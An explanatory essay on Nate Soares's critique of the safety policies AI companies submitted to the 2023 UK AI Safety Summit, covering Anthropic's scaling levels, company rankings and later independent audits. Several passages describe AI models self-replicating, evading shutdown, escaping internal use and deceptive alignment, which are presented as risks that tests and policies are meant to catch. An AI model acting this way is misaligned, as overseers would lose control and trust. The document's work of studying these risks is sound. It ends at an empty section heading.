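# Nate Soares's assessment of the AI safety policies submitted to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

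## What did the UK government ask AI companies for, and who answered?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* on 31 October 2023, the day before an international summit on AI safety opened in Britain. The British government had asked the leading AI developers to set out their safety policies under nine headings. Soares commented on each heading, listed measures he thought governments should prioritize, and ranked six companies' answers, all of which he found inadequate.

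### The summit and the request

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, with room for around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covered "frontier AI", which the government defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's introduction to the event, singles out two dangers: misuse, such as an attacker using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums.

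The government also set five objectives for the summit. One was to agree on "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety", and the request to companies served that objective. Ministers told Parliament that formal talks with other countries and with AI developers had begun on 4 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). By the end of September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the companies to outline their policies in nine areas. The government encouraged them to answer but did not require it.

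The table below lists the nine areas in the government's order. The last column shows how many practices officials listed under each area in their own paper, which they published alongside the companies' answers.

| Area | What it covers | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which levels of risk call for which safeguards, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready | 7 |
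| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, and having people attack or misuse them on purpose to find weaknesses | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other developers, users and the public about a model and its risks, each in suitable detail | 3 |
| Security controls including securing model weights | Protecting the company's systems from theft and sabotage, including the weights: the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow whoever holds them to run and alter it | 8 |
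| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws, much as software firms do with "bug bounties" | 3 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and similar techniques that show whether AI made or changed a piece of content | 3 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Safety research, tools against likely harms, and work with outside researchers on effects on society | 4 |
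| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watching how people use a released model, filtering harmful requests, restricting abusers and, at worst, withdrawing the model | 6 |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data and removing material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities | 4 |

Six of the nine areas, from evaluations to research on risks, repeated voluntary commitments that many of the companies had made in July 2023. The government put responsible capability scaling at the top of the list and added misuse monitoring and data controls at the end.

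### What came out on 27 October 2023

Six companies published their answers on Friday 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the UK Government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Donelan called the exercise "the start of the conversation".

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published at the same time, divides the nine areas into 42 practices, some of them demanding. Under responsible capability scaling, for instance, a company would assess a model's risks both before developing it and before releasing it. It would set thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It would commit beforehand to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to stop training or reduce access if a model reached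 a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under evaluations, independent testers would examine models before release, with enough time and with access to versions that lack the usual safety measures.

None of this was binding. Officials described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, declined to recommend any particular combination of practices, and wrote that the companies were best placed to judge which ones applied to them. A company could therefore write something under all nine headings while adopting only some of the practices listed there. Officials had shown the paper to the companies before publishing it.

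In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 reviewers scored every company against the 42 practices in the government's paper. Soares instead quoted the government's one-sentence description of each area and responded to that, without discussing the 42 practices. His opinions of the requests therefore apply only to the headings, and a heading such as "responsible capability scaling" is much vaguer than the seven practices under it.

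The press release of 27 October names only six companies, but the UK Government's collection of the answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023), lists seven. The seventh was Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant. Its *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, one day before Soares published. The company promised to check for safety at each increase in scale and to hold back any model that failed its internal tests, but it named no capability that would make it stop training. Soares said in a footnote that Inflection was a late addition and that he would not review its policy, so his ranking covers six companies.

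### Anthropic's responsible scaling policy

The heading most important to Soares's argument was scaling, which here means making AI models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power and data. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published statement of which model capabilities would require which safeguards before it trains or releases further models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. That policy was Anthropic's, and it took effect on 19 September, less than six weeks before the answers to the government came out.

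The policy deals only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels are for more dangerous models and require stricter safeguards.

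- ASL-1 is for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that are not yet of practical use. A model might give information about bioweapons that no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to help anyone. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 here and thought that other companies' current models probably belonged here too.
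- ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or that show a low-level ability to act on their own.
- ASL-4 and everything above it had no definition yet.

Anthropic's containment measures at each level covered the risks of merely having the model, since a thief could misuse it or it might escape during internal use. Its deployment measures covered the risks of letting anyone use the model, including the company's own staff. For an ASL-3 model, containment required security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could not steal them without significant expense. Deployment required that leading experts spend many hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

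Anthropic committed to testing whether a model needed the next level of safeguards every three months, and also each time the model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in method, so it increases with better algorithms as well as bigger machines. One ASL-3 test measures autonomy. A model meets the threshold if it succeeds half the time overall on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

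Since a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic intended the tests to trigger before that point, with a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute. If a model reaches the trigger point just after passing a test, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next one, which still leaves it short of the level that worried Anthropic. This reasoning depends on the tests being good, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model could do.

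If a test indicates that a model may be close to the next level and the containment measures for that level are ready, Anthropic puts them in place and continues training. Otherwise it pauses training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one and amends the policy before resuming. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed that level, Anthropic locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them.

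This is what people meant when they called RSPs conditional pauses. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the part of its answer to the government on this area, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. But it could imagine loosening the restrictions considerably, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

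The policy is weakest at its upper levels, which are undefined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, and to design tests to detect when a model was approaching it, before training its first ASL-3 model. It argued that any definition written in 2023 would almost certainly not last, and compared the policy to "building the airplane while flying it". Its early guess was that ASL-4 might cover models that had become the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks, or that could copy themselves and evade shutdown in the real world. In September 2023, Anthropic had therefore committed to concrete safeguards for the level above its current models, but only to writing safeguards for the level after that.

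None of the other five companies had published anything that far along. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its approach for future models, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted, and Microsoft referred to the policy that OpenAI was working on. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes that policy, the Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP), entirely in the future tense. A new team named Preparedness would develop it, and it would cover tests, protective actions and oversight. OpenAI deliberately avoided the word "scaling", reasoning that better algorithms can make a model's capabilities jump without much more scale. It already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability threshold, though OpenAI (2023) acknowledged that this board did not decide whether to train them.

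OpenAI published the finished document in December 2023 under another name, the Preparedness Framework. It was 27 pages long, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not get the risk below critical. Soares did not have this document when he compared the two companies, so he was comparing Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's announcement of one.

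### Who wrote the assessment, and how

MIRI is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that has worked for many years on the dangers of AI more capable than people. The whole essay reflects Soares's view that any technical work bringing such AI closer carries an unacceptable risk. He saw only "some faint hope" that researchers could learn within the coming decades to make it reliably do what people intend. His main aim was therefore "an indefinite pause on progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), with the effort going into other technologies instead. Given that position, he would find any policy for careful scaling inadequate, however well a company wrote it, which helps explain his low opinion of the answers.

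Soares judged the companies "on a skim" of their policies, filling in gaps with what he already knew about the companies. Matthew Gray read the policies more closely and wrote a substantial part of the section on the companies, including his own ranking and a short description of each one. Soares said he respected Gray's reasoning, and he changed one placement in his own ranking before publication because of it.

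A third person, Rob Bensinger, also worked on the text, though the copies describe his role differently. On MIRI's site, Soares thanks him for helping to "heavily edit and revise" the post. The copy on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, credits him with assembling and editing Soares's draft and "occasionally rephrasing/extending" it, and adds that Soares gave the result only a shallow approval. Some of the wording may therefore be Bensinger's, which is a reason not to rely heavily on single phrases. The copies also differ slightly in substance. MIRI's places OpenAI's policy "closely" behind Anthropic's, whereas the LessWrong copy omits "closely" and adds that OpenAI might overtake Anthropic once it had written its RDP.

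Both give the same two overall verdicts. Soares wrote of the government's requests that "most of these are fine asks" but that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments", meaning that people who do not answer to a company should estimate the danger it poses. He wrote of the companies' policies that "none are close to adequate", though some were "importantly better than others" and most of the companies at least did better than deny the main risks outright.

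## What did Soares think of the requests, and what did he want instead?

Soares had few objections to the requests, but he doubted they would do much to reduce the danger that worried him most, which was that AI more capable than people would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite pause and valued each request mainly for what it might contribute to one, so he was lukewarm about measures that many people consider central to AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

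### His verdicts on eight of the nine areas

Soares thought that nobody could yet scale frontier AI responsibly. Of the other eight areas, he was most positive about model reporting and security. Given his wish for a pause, he thought reporting was "clearly good" and advised building the infrastructure for it. Reporting would support a pause because a government has to know about work in order to stop it.

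On security, Soares wanted the government to go further and say outright that developers cannot keep releasing model weights forever. He thought that at some point, "possibly in a few decades, possibly next year", models would be so capable that releasing them would effectively guarantee human extinction. He also thought publishing weights and research ideas already did more harm than good, because it brought more developers into the race and made it harder to slow down. If a company kept a dangerous discovery private, earlier published work would make it easier for others to reconstruct. Publishing also encouraged researchers to share results out of habit, without thinking about the long-term consequences.

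Officials were less decided about releasing weights. In the UK Government's paper on the 42 practices, they warned that a company cannot recall released weights and that users may remove the safeguards. But they said the benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, may sometimes outweigh these risks, and they did not set a point at which releases should stop. Soares's claim about extinction depends on his belief that nobody will know how to control very capable models. Someone who expects defenders with the same models to keep up with attackers would have less reason to accept his claim.

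He was milder about vulnerability reporting, which he said "doesn't hurt", and about labels for AI-generated material. He called the labels good infrastructure, especially if building them also created the ability to track down violations. Instead, he wanted governments to know everyone who is building AI and to make sure they follow basic precautions. The three practices officials listed under this heading would not achieve that. Watermarks and databases of AI output help people trace a picture or a text, but not find out who is training a new model.

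Soares described evaluations as "at least harmless". He pointed out that companies would have to test more than the underlying models, and he asked what would happen once a test found something dangerous. He thought red teaming would be central if researchers were in a position to make very capable AI safe. He believed they mostly were not, so he thought the main benefits of testing were that it might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner and might slow the race a little. Officials had partly anticipated his practical points by suggesting that companies let outside testers study whole products, including filters and plug-ins, and have a process ready for responding to the results. But they expected companies to use the results to choose safeguards, whereas Soares hoped the results would persuade people to stop.

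Soares considered misuse monitoring and data controls minor. He called monitoring "nice to have" but thought it probably wouldn't do much to prevent extinction, and he doubted that checking training data would matter for long. Officials acknowledged that a model can sometimes work out or discover information that its developers removed from the training data.

Soares most criticized the request for research to "identify and address the emerging risks" of frontier AI. The word "identify" suggested to him more philosophizing about AI, and he thought there was already plenty of that. He objected more seriously to "address", which made him think of companies watching their language models for risky behaviour and fixing each problem before moving on. He thought it likely that the current approach to building AI could not safely produce AI far more capable than people, and that a very different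 and more transparent approach would be necessary. In that case, fixing problems one at a time would only take developers further with an approach they should abandon. He would have preferred the government to ask for "technical AI alignment research", meaning work on making AI reliably do what people intend, because such research might conclude that the current approach must be abandoned.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the detailed practices. Officials did ask for alignment research, under the name "reliability and controllability", but only as one of ten research topics, which also included privacy and false information. They did not raise the possibility that a whole approach might fail. Soares was criticizing the government's wording, not necessarily the companies' answers. Gray thought OpenAI had answered surprisingly well, because it said openly that current alignment techniques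 rely on human supervision and would not work for AI much smarter than people.

### Five priorities for governments

Soares considered asking companies for safety policies useful, but much less important than several other steps. In the essay on MIRI's site he gives five, "off the top of my head":

1. Set limits on the computing power that AI companies may use and, more generally, on the capabilities of their models.
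2. Centralize AI chips and monitor them.
3. Halt the development of better chips indefinitely.
4. Set up independent assessments of the risks that companies pose.
5. Have a well-developed plan for what to do "when we get to the brink".

He did not explain the first three, but they support each other. A government can enforce a limit on computing power only if it knows where the chips are, and better chips would let a developer do more with the few it managed to hide. The British request included only a weaker, related measure. Officials suggested that, before training a model, a company tell the government the most computing power it planned to use, where the computers were and who supplied them. This would give the government some of the information it needs to enforce a limit, but it would not set one.

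Soares returned to these ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They called for an international ban on developing AI more capable than people, and suggested making it illegal to hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025, MIRI researchers released a draft treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI and require AI chips to be monitored.

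The fifth priority, the plan for the brink, concerns what happens after a safety policy works as intended. Suppose tests reveal dangerous capabilities and the leading companies announce that they cannot safely continue, but smaller research groups are not far behind. The leaders' pause then helps only until the smaller groups catch up. Soares did not expect the problems to be easy to solve in that time. He thought people might identify many risks but be unable to deal with them until long after the technology had become cheap and widely available.

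Officials had considered emergencies, but only within a single company. They suggested that a company prepare to withdraw a model quickly, hold practice runs, and decide beforehand who may approve a withdrawal. None of this would affect a second developer with a similar model. When Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in 2026, it cited the risk of pausing while others continued. Soares did not write the plan he asked for. His first three priorities might supply part of it, since a government that monitored the chips would at least know which smaller groups it had to stop.

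Soares left alignment research off the list because he doubted that the relevant people could judge whether it was making progress. If a regulator allowed companies to continue once they had solved the alignment problem, both the regulator and the companies would need to recognize a real solution. He also considered making companies prove that they understood how a model works before scaling further, but he thought regulators would find this very difficult to carry out, and he did not want it to get in the way of a complete halt.

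Soares would rather see researchers and governments invest in other routes to greater intelligence. He named whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and cognitive augmentation (improving people's own thinking). The pause would give these alternatives time to develop.

### The panel of actuaries

Soares developed the fourth priority in the most detail. He recommended that a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who estimate risks for insurers, assess the danger from each major AI company. He thought a company's written answers and its red team's expertise mattered much less than its actions and their results. Since every company would say it was being careful enough, he wanted a way to reach "consensus estimates" of how risky the companies really were without relying on their word.

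The panel would assess risk separately from "the value on offer". Soares did not argue for this at length, but his remarks on insurance suggest a reason. A company and its customers get much of the benefit of a new model, while everyone on Earth shares the risk. If one body weighs both and announces only that the benefits are greater, people cannot tell how much risk they are bearing for someone else's benefit.

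The estimates would help determine whether a company may continue. In the version Soares considered theoretically purer, they would set an insurance premium that the company would pay immediately to the people it puts at risk, because ordinary insurance pays after a loss, which would be too late for people who had died.

A rough calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how large the premium could be. Suppose the panel estimates a one in ten thousand chance that a company's work will kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, the premium would be $800 billion. The premium would therefore work much like a ban for any company whose estimated risk was not tiny.

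In a footnote, Soares wrote that he wanted someone to hold part of the money for possible future people, because the company is gambling with their fate too. If only living people received money, they would have a selfish reason to accept small gains for themselves in exchange for enormous losses to later generations. He also wanted the actuaries to consider humanity's long-term future and all the resources it might one day reach. This would make the premium even larger, and much more dependent on philosophical assumptions about how to value possible lives.

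The main difficulty is estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and here there are none. Informed people disagree enormously about the probability, so whoever chose the panel would largely determine the premium. Soares's own doubt about alignment research adds another problem. If nobody can tell whether a company has made its AI safer, the panel can't tell how much to reduce its estimate. He could reply that the estimate should stay high until someone can tell, which is consistent with his desire for a pause, but a company that believed it had solved the problem would be unlikely to accept the result as neutral.

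### Was independent assessment missing from the requests?

Soares's complaint that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing" is fair as a criticism of the nine short descriptions he quoted. The closest any of them comes is to invite outsiders to report flaws. It is less fair to the 42 practices, four of which give outsiders a role in checking a company's work:

- Under responsible capability scaling, outsiders verify that a company is following its own policy, for example through independent audits.
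- Under evaluations, independent testers examine models, especially before release.
- Under reporting, companies give independent third parties the information they need for evaluations and technical audits.
- Under data controls, outside auditors examine the training data.

Officials also suggested that companies describe any "internal and external risk assessments" to the government before training a model. So they had clearly thought of such assessments, but none of the 42 practices is to commission one.

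Soares's panel would still have been new. In the government's scheme, outsiders check parts of the work, such as a model or a dataset, while the company produces the overall risk assessment. Officials wanted that assessment to consider the model's potential benefits too, but Soares wanted to avoid mixing the two. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, preferably after consulting others. Nobody outside the company estimates the total danger it poses, and no outside estimate determines whether it may continue. Officials described the market for outside audits as "nascent", so even these limited checks depended on organizations that barely existed.

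### Independent assessment since 2023

Soares wrote that he had not seen others discussing independent risk assessment much. It has since become a distinct topic. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Companies have also begun to let outsiders assess them, though these arrangements fall well short of the panel he wanted.

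Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In an external review, an outside organization receives a nearly complete private version of the report and publishes its opinion of the reasoning, the overall level of risk and the redactions. The organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must approve the choice. The trust can also request a review itself.

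Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff, or that AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Whether Anthropic must bring in a reviewer therefore depends partly on its own judgement, which the reviewer is supposed to check. Williams and Freund criticized the narrow conditions in the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research group GovAI, and wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic gave the trust its powers over external review two months later, which answers a small part of that criticism.

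These reviews have the independence that Soares asked for, and they address the overall level of risk. But they cover only one company, no one pays a premium, and Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. Anthropic also explains in each report whether the benefits justify the risks, although it analyses the remaining risk separately first. The policy comes closer to Soares's proposal in its recommendations for the whole industry, where Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

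METR has done most of the reviewing so far. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also ran a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The trial is the closest of all these exercises to a panel that assesses the major companies side by side, although it covered only one kind of risk.

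In the autumn, METR carried out its most thorough study of a single company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

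In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and Soares in particular would not want such information to spread. But the public must now trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement only because METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion.

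The work also produced a good example of why Soares did not want to rely on companies' own statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the private report could see how close the estimate was to two. Still, METR described the risk in words such as "low", which would not be enough to calculate a premium, and its findings did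 not determine whether Anthropic could continue.

The arrangement covering the most companies is also the vaguest. On 29 September 2026, technology executives and President Trump agreed to voluntary safety standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Amazon and Microsoft, which answered the British government in 2023, are not among them. The six also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

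Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Monitoring model safety could also mean far less than estimating the danger a company poses to everyone else. Each company hires its own auditor, who has a reason to keep the client satisfied. Soares wanted assessors without that incentive, and Anthropic warns, in its own rules for external reviewers, against choosing teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income.

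## How did Soares rank the companies, and did other reviewers agree?

Soares put Anthropic's policy first and Meta's last. Gray and a separate group of reviewers read the same answers and largely agreed with him about the top and bottom of the list. They disagreed about the middle, especially about OpenAI.

### Two standards and three rankings

Soares held the policies to two standards. He judged that no company met the higher one, "basic sanity / minimal adequacy", because every policy implied "imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilization writ large". He thought any step towards AI more capable than people was too dangerous, so a company could probably have met this standard only by promising not to take such steps.

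Soares's lower standard was "making lip service to many of the right high-level ideals and priorities", which he meant as faint praise for companies that at least named the right problems. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI met it, and that Microsoft either came close or barely met it, perhaps because of its relationship with OpenAI. In a footnote on MIRI's site, he wrote that he would give all the companies an F, though some would get a much higher F than others.

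The table below compares his ranking with Gray's and with the scores from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' review, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge.

| Company | Soares | Gray | CFI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Joint 1st | 82% |
| OpenAI | 2nd, close behind Anthropic | Joint 1st | 74% |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, far behind OpenAI | 3rd, far behind the top two | 75% |
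| Microsoft | 4th, close behind DeepMind | 4th, far behind DeepMind | 75% |
| Amazon | 5th, far behind Microsoft | 5th, a little behind Microsoft | 58% |
| Meta | 6th, far behind Amazon | 6th, far behind Amazon | 48% |

Soares and Gray discussed their rankings with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their agreement with the CFI reviewers.

### What the companies wrote

Gray thought the answers were mostly about security, such as preventing outsiders from stealing a model's weights, and safe deployment, which meant not releasing a model that escapes control or helps a customer do something catastrophic. These take different skills. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most serious about safe deployment but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's, although he did not know how well Amazon protected its AI teams in particular. Someone who worried mainly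 about theft might therefore have ranked the companies quite differently.

Soares preferred Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4, the level for models well beyond those of 2023, more seriously. This was a weak reason, since Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. Soares also admitted that he might have missed some seriousness in OpenAI's plans. Gray described Anthropic as a believer in evaluations and responsible scaling but "aspirational about security". Unlike older technology companies, which had decades of experience to cite, Anthropic could point only to its calls for stronger security at AI companies.

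Gray thought highly of OpenAI because of its alignment research. In its answer, OpenAI aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. A new team, Superalignment, would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a large amount of computing power. OpenAI planned to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. Gray considered the plan "wildly unrealistic". He still gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging the problem and for making a prediction that could turn out wrong, and he wanted other companies to do the same.

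In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above DeepMind because DeepMind seemed to him to be steering the discussion towards short-term concerns about bias. Gray replied that DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas. He thought DeepMind mentioned bias as part of Google's track record, not to play down larger dangers. His main evidence was DeepMind's list of flaws that outsiders might report for a reward, which included a model that helps a user "assemble a bioweapon". This persuaded Soares to move DeepMind slightly above Microsoft.

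DeepMind's answer contains stronger evidence for Gray's view than the example he chose. In its introduction, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that future models might plausibly develop weapons or manipulate people into harmful acts, and that failures of alignment might lead them to do harm that nobody intended. It also outlined a scheme for sorting models by risk:

1. Before training, the company would put a model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error.
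2. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than expected.
3. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee.

DeepMind was still exploring this scheme and did not name any capability that would put a model in a particular category. But the outline is more substantial than the "low-content corporate platitudes" that Soares saw in the company's policy.

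Gray had a different complaint about DeepMind, that it kept changing the subject to scientific progress, and he was right. In the section on monitoring for misuse, DeepMind described how it tracked the use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It reported more than a million users and potential savings of trillions of dollars, but not whether anyone had tried to design something harmful. It also added a long section called "AI for Good", which was not one of the government's nine areas.

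Gray wrote that Microsoft, by contrast, "never once" brought up biological risks, catastrophes or nuclear risks. This is slightly wrong, because Microsoft said that it was preparing for independent experts to test any highly capable models it might train itself, and that the tests would cover biosecurity. It did not mention catastrophes or nuclear weapons, but it asked people to read its answer together with OpenAI's, because OpenAI developed the frontier models that Microsoft sold. OpenAI covered both subjects, and reported that testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help people obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The model sometimes saved them several hours of research, but access to it was not enough on its own to obtain such weapons.

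Microsoft also supported a globally coordinated system of licences for developing highly capable models. Neither Soares nor Gray mentioned this, even though governments could refuse to grant the licences, which is closer to what Soares wanted than most of the practices on the British list.

Soares seems not to have updated the whole essay after Gray changed his mind. His ranking puts DeepMind above Microsoft, but the next paragraph still describes Microsoft as close to the "lip service" standard and DeepMind as clearly below it. Someone could hold both opinions, for instance if they thought Microsoft named better priorities but DeepMind had better practices, but the paragraph is more likely left over from the earlier draft.

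Gray thought Amazon's answer was only modestly worse than Microsoft's. He saw Amazon as an experienced technology company that wanted to sell products and took security seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found the answer short, with a strong section on the physical security of data centres. They took off points because Amazon did not commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments.

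Gray described Meta as "fighting the brief", meaning that it disputed what the government was asking for. The clearest example is misuse monitoring, where Meta (2023) wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer on reporting flaws. There, Meta listed ways to report bugs and harmful output, and argued that thousands of outside contributors find and fix problems faster than one company can. It accepted that some models are unsuitable for open release. But collecting reports is different from monitoring, and a company that has released a model's weights cannot watch what people do with their own copies. Even a carefully written, honest answer from Meta would therefore have scored badly on monitoring. Its promise to protect model weights likewise covered only unreleased models.

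Meta was more direct than Microsoft about one danger that Soares and Gray cared about. It had tested whether its Llama 2 models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, called the findings marginal, and said it had dealt with them. Safeguards are less reassuring in an open model, because users may remove them.

Gray later read Inflection's answer too and commented on it under the essay. He thought the company said the right things about red teaming and security, but its basic plan worried him. Inflection wanted to build a personal AI to be people's companion, teacher and coach for years or even decades. Gray thought that an AI specialising in human psychology, and in changing what people think and do, could easily serve bad ends and was at high risk of escaping oversight. He saw a high potential for "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only to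 hide different aims, and found nothing in the answer about research on that risk. He would have preferred that nobody build such an AI until much later.

### How the CFI reviewers reached a different order

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored each company's policy against the government's 42 practices. A policy got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed, so a perfect score was 84 points. The 15 reviewers included researchers in AI alignment, regulation, forecasting and security, and at least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The team converted the totals into letter grades. Anthropic got a B, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI each got a C, Amazon got an E and Meta got an F.

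One point is worth about 1.2%, so DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 63 points (75%) and OpenAI scored 62 (74%). If the reviewers had changed a single "maybe" to a "yes" for OpenAI, all three companies would have tied. The review therefore gives almost no reason to think OpenAI's policy was worse than the other two. It also does not support the large gap Gray saw between DeepMind and Microsoft.

Anthropic's lead is larger but comes mainly from one area, responsible capability scaling. It scored 69 points (82%), six more than either DeepMind or Microsoft. The seven practices in that area were worth 14 points in total, and Anthropic was the only company that had published a policy on scaling. DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all lost points mainly there. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data and not about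 training data in general. Soares considered data controls minor, so this mistake would hardly have mattered to him.

The method also explains why OpenAI did better with Gray than with CFI. Every practice counted equally, so labelling AI-generated images was worth as much as preparing to pause. The reviewers called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but this gave it no advantage because all six companies met the practice of conducting such research. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded this practice too broadly. Vague answers could also earn a respectable score. A company that got "maybe" for all 42 practices would have scored 50%, more than Meta.

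CFI and Soares could both be right, because CFI measured how well a policy matched the government's list, while Soares judged whether it was adequate to the danger. The list allows a company to keep scaling if it takes enough precautions, so even a company with all 84 points could get an F from Soares. A company that had given up frontier AI would satisfy him, but it would have little to report under most of the nine headings.

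The CFI reviewers did not find their own results reassuring either. They called for regulation and found several practices that no company followed, such as inviting outsiders to examine training data and preparing for the worst cases of misuse.

### The policy that OpenAI had not yet published

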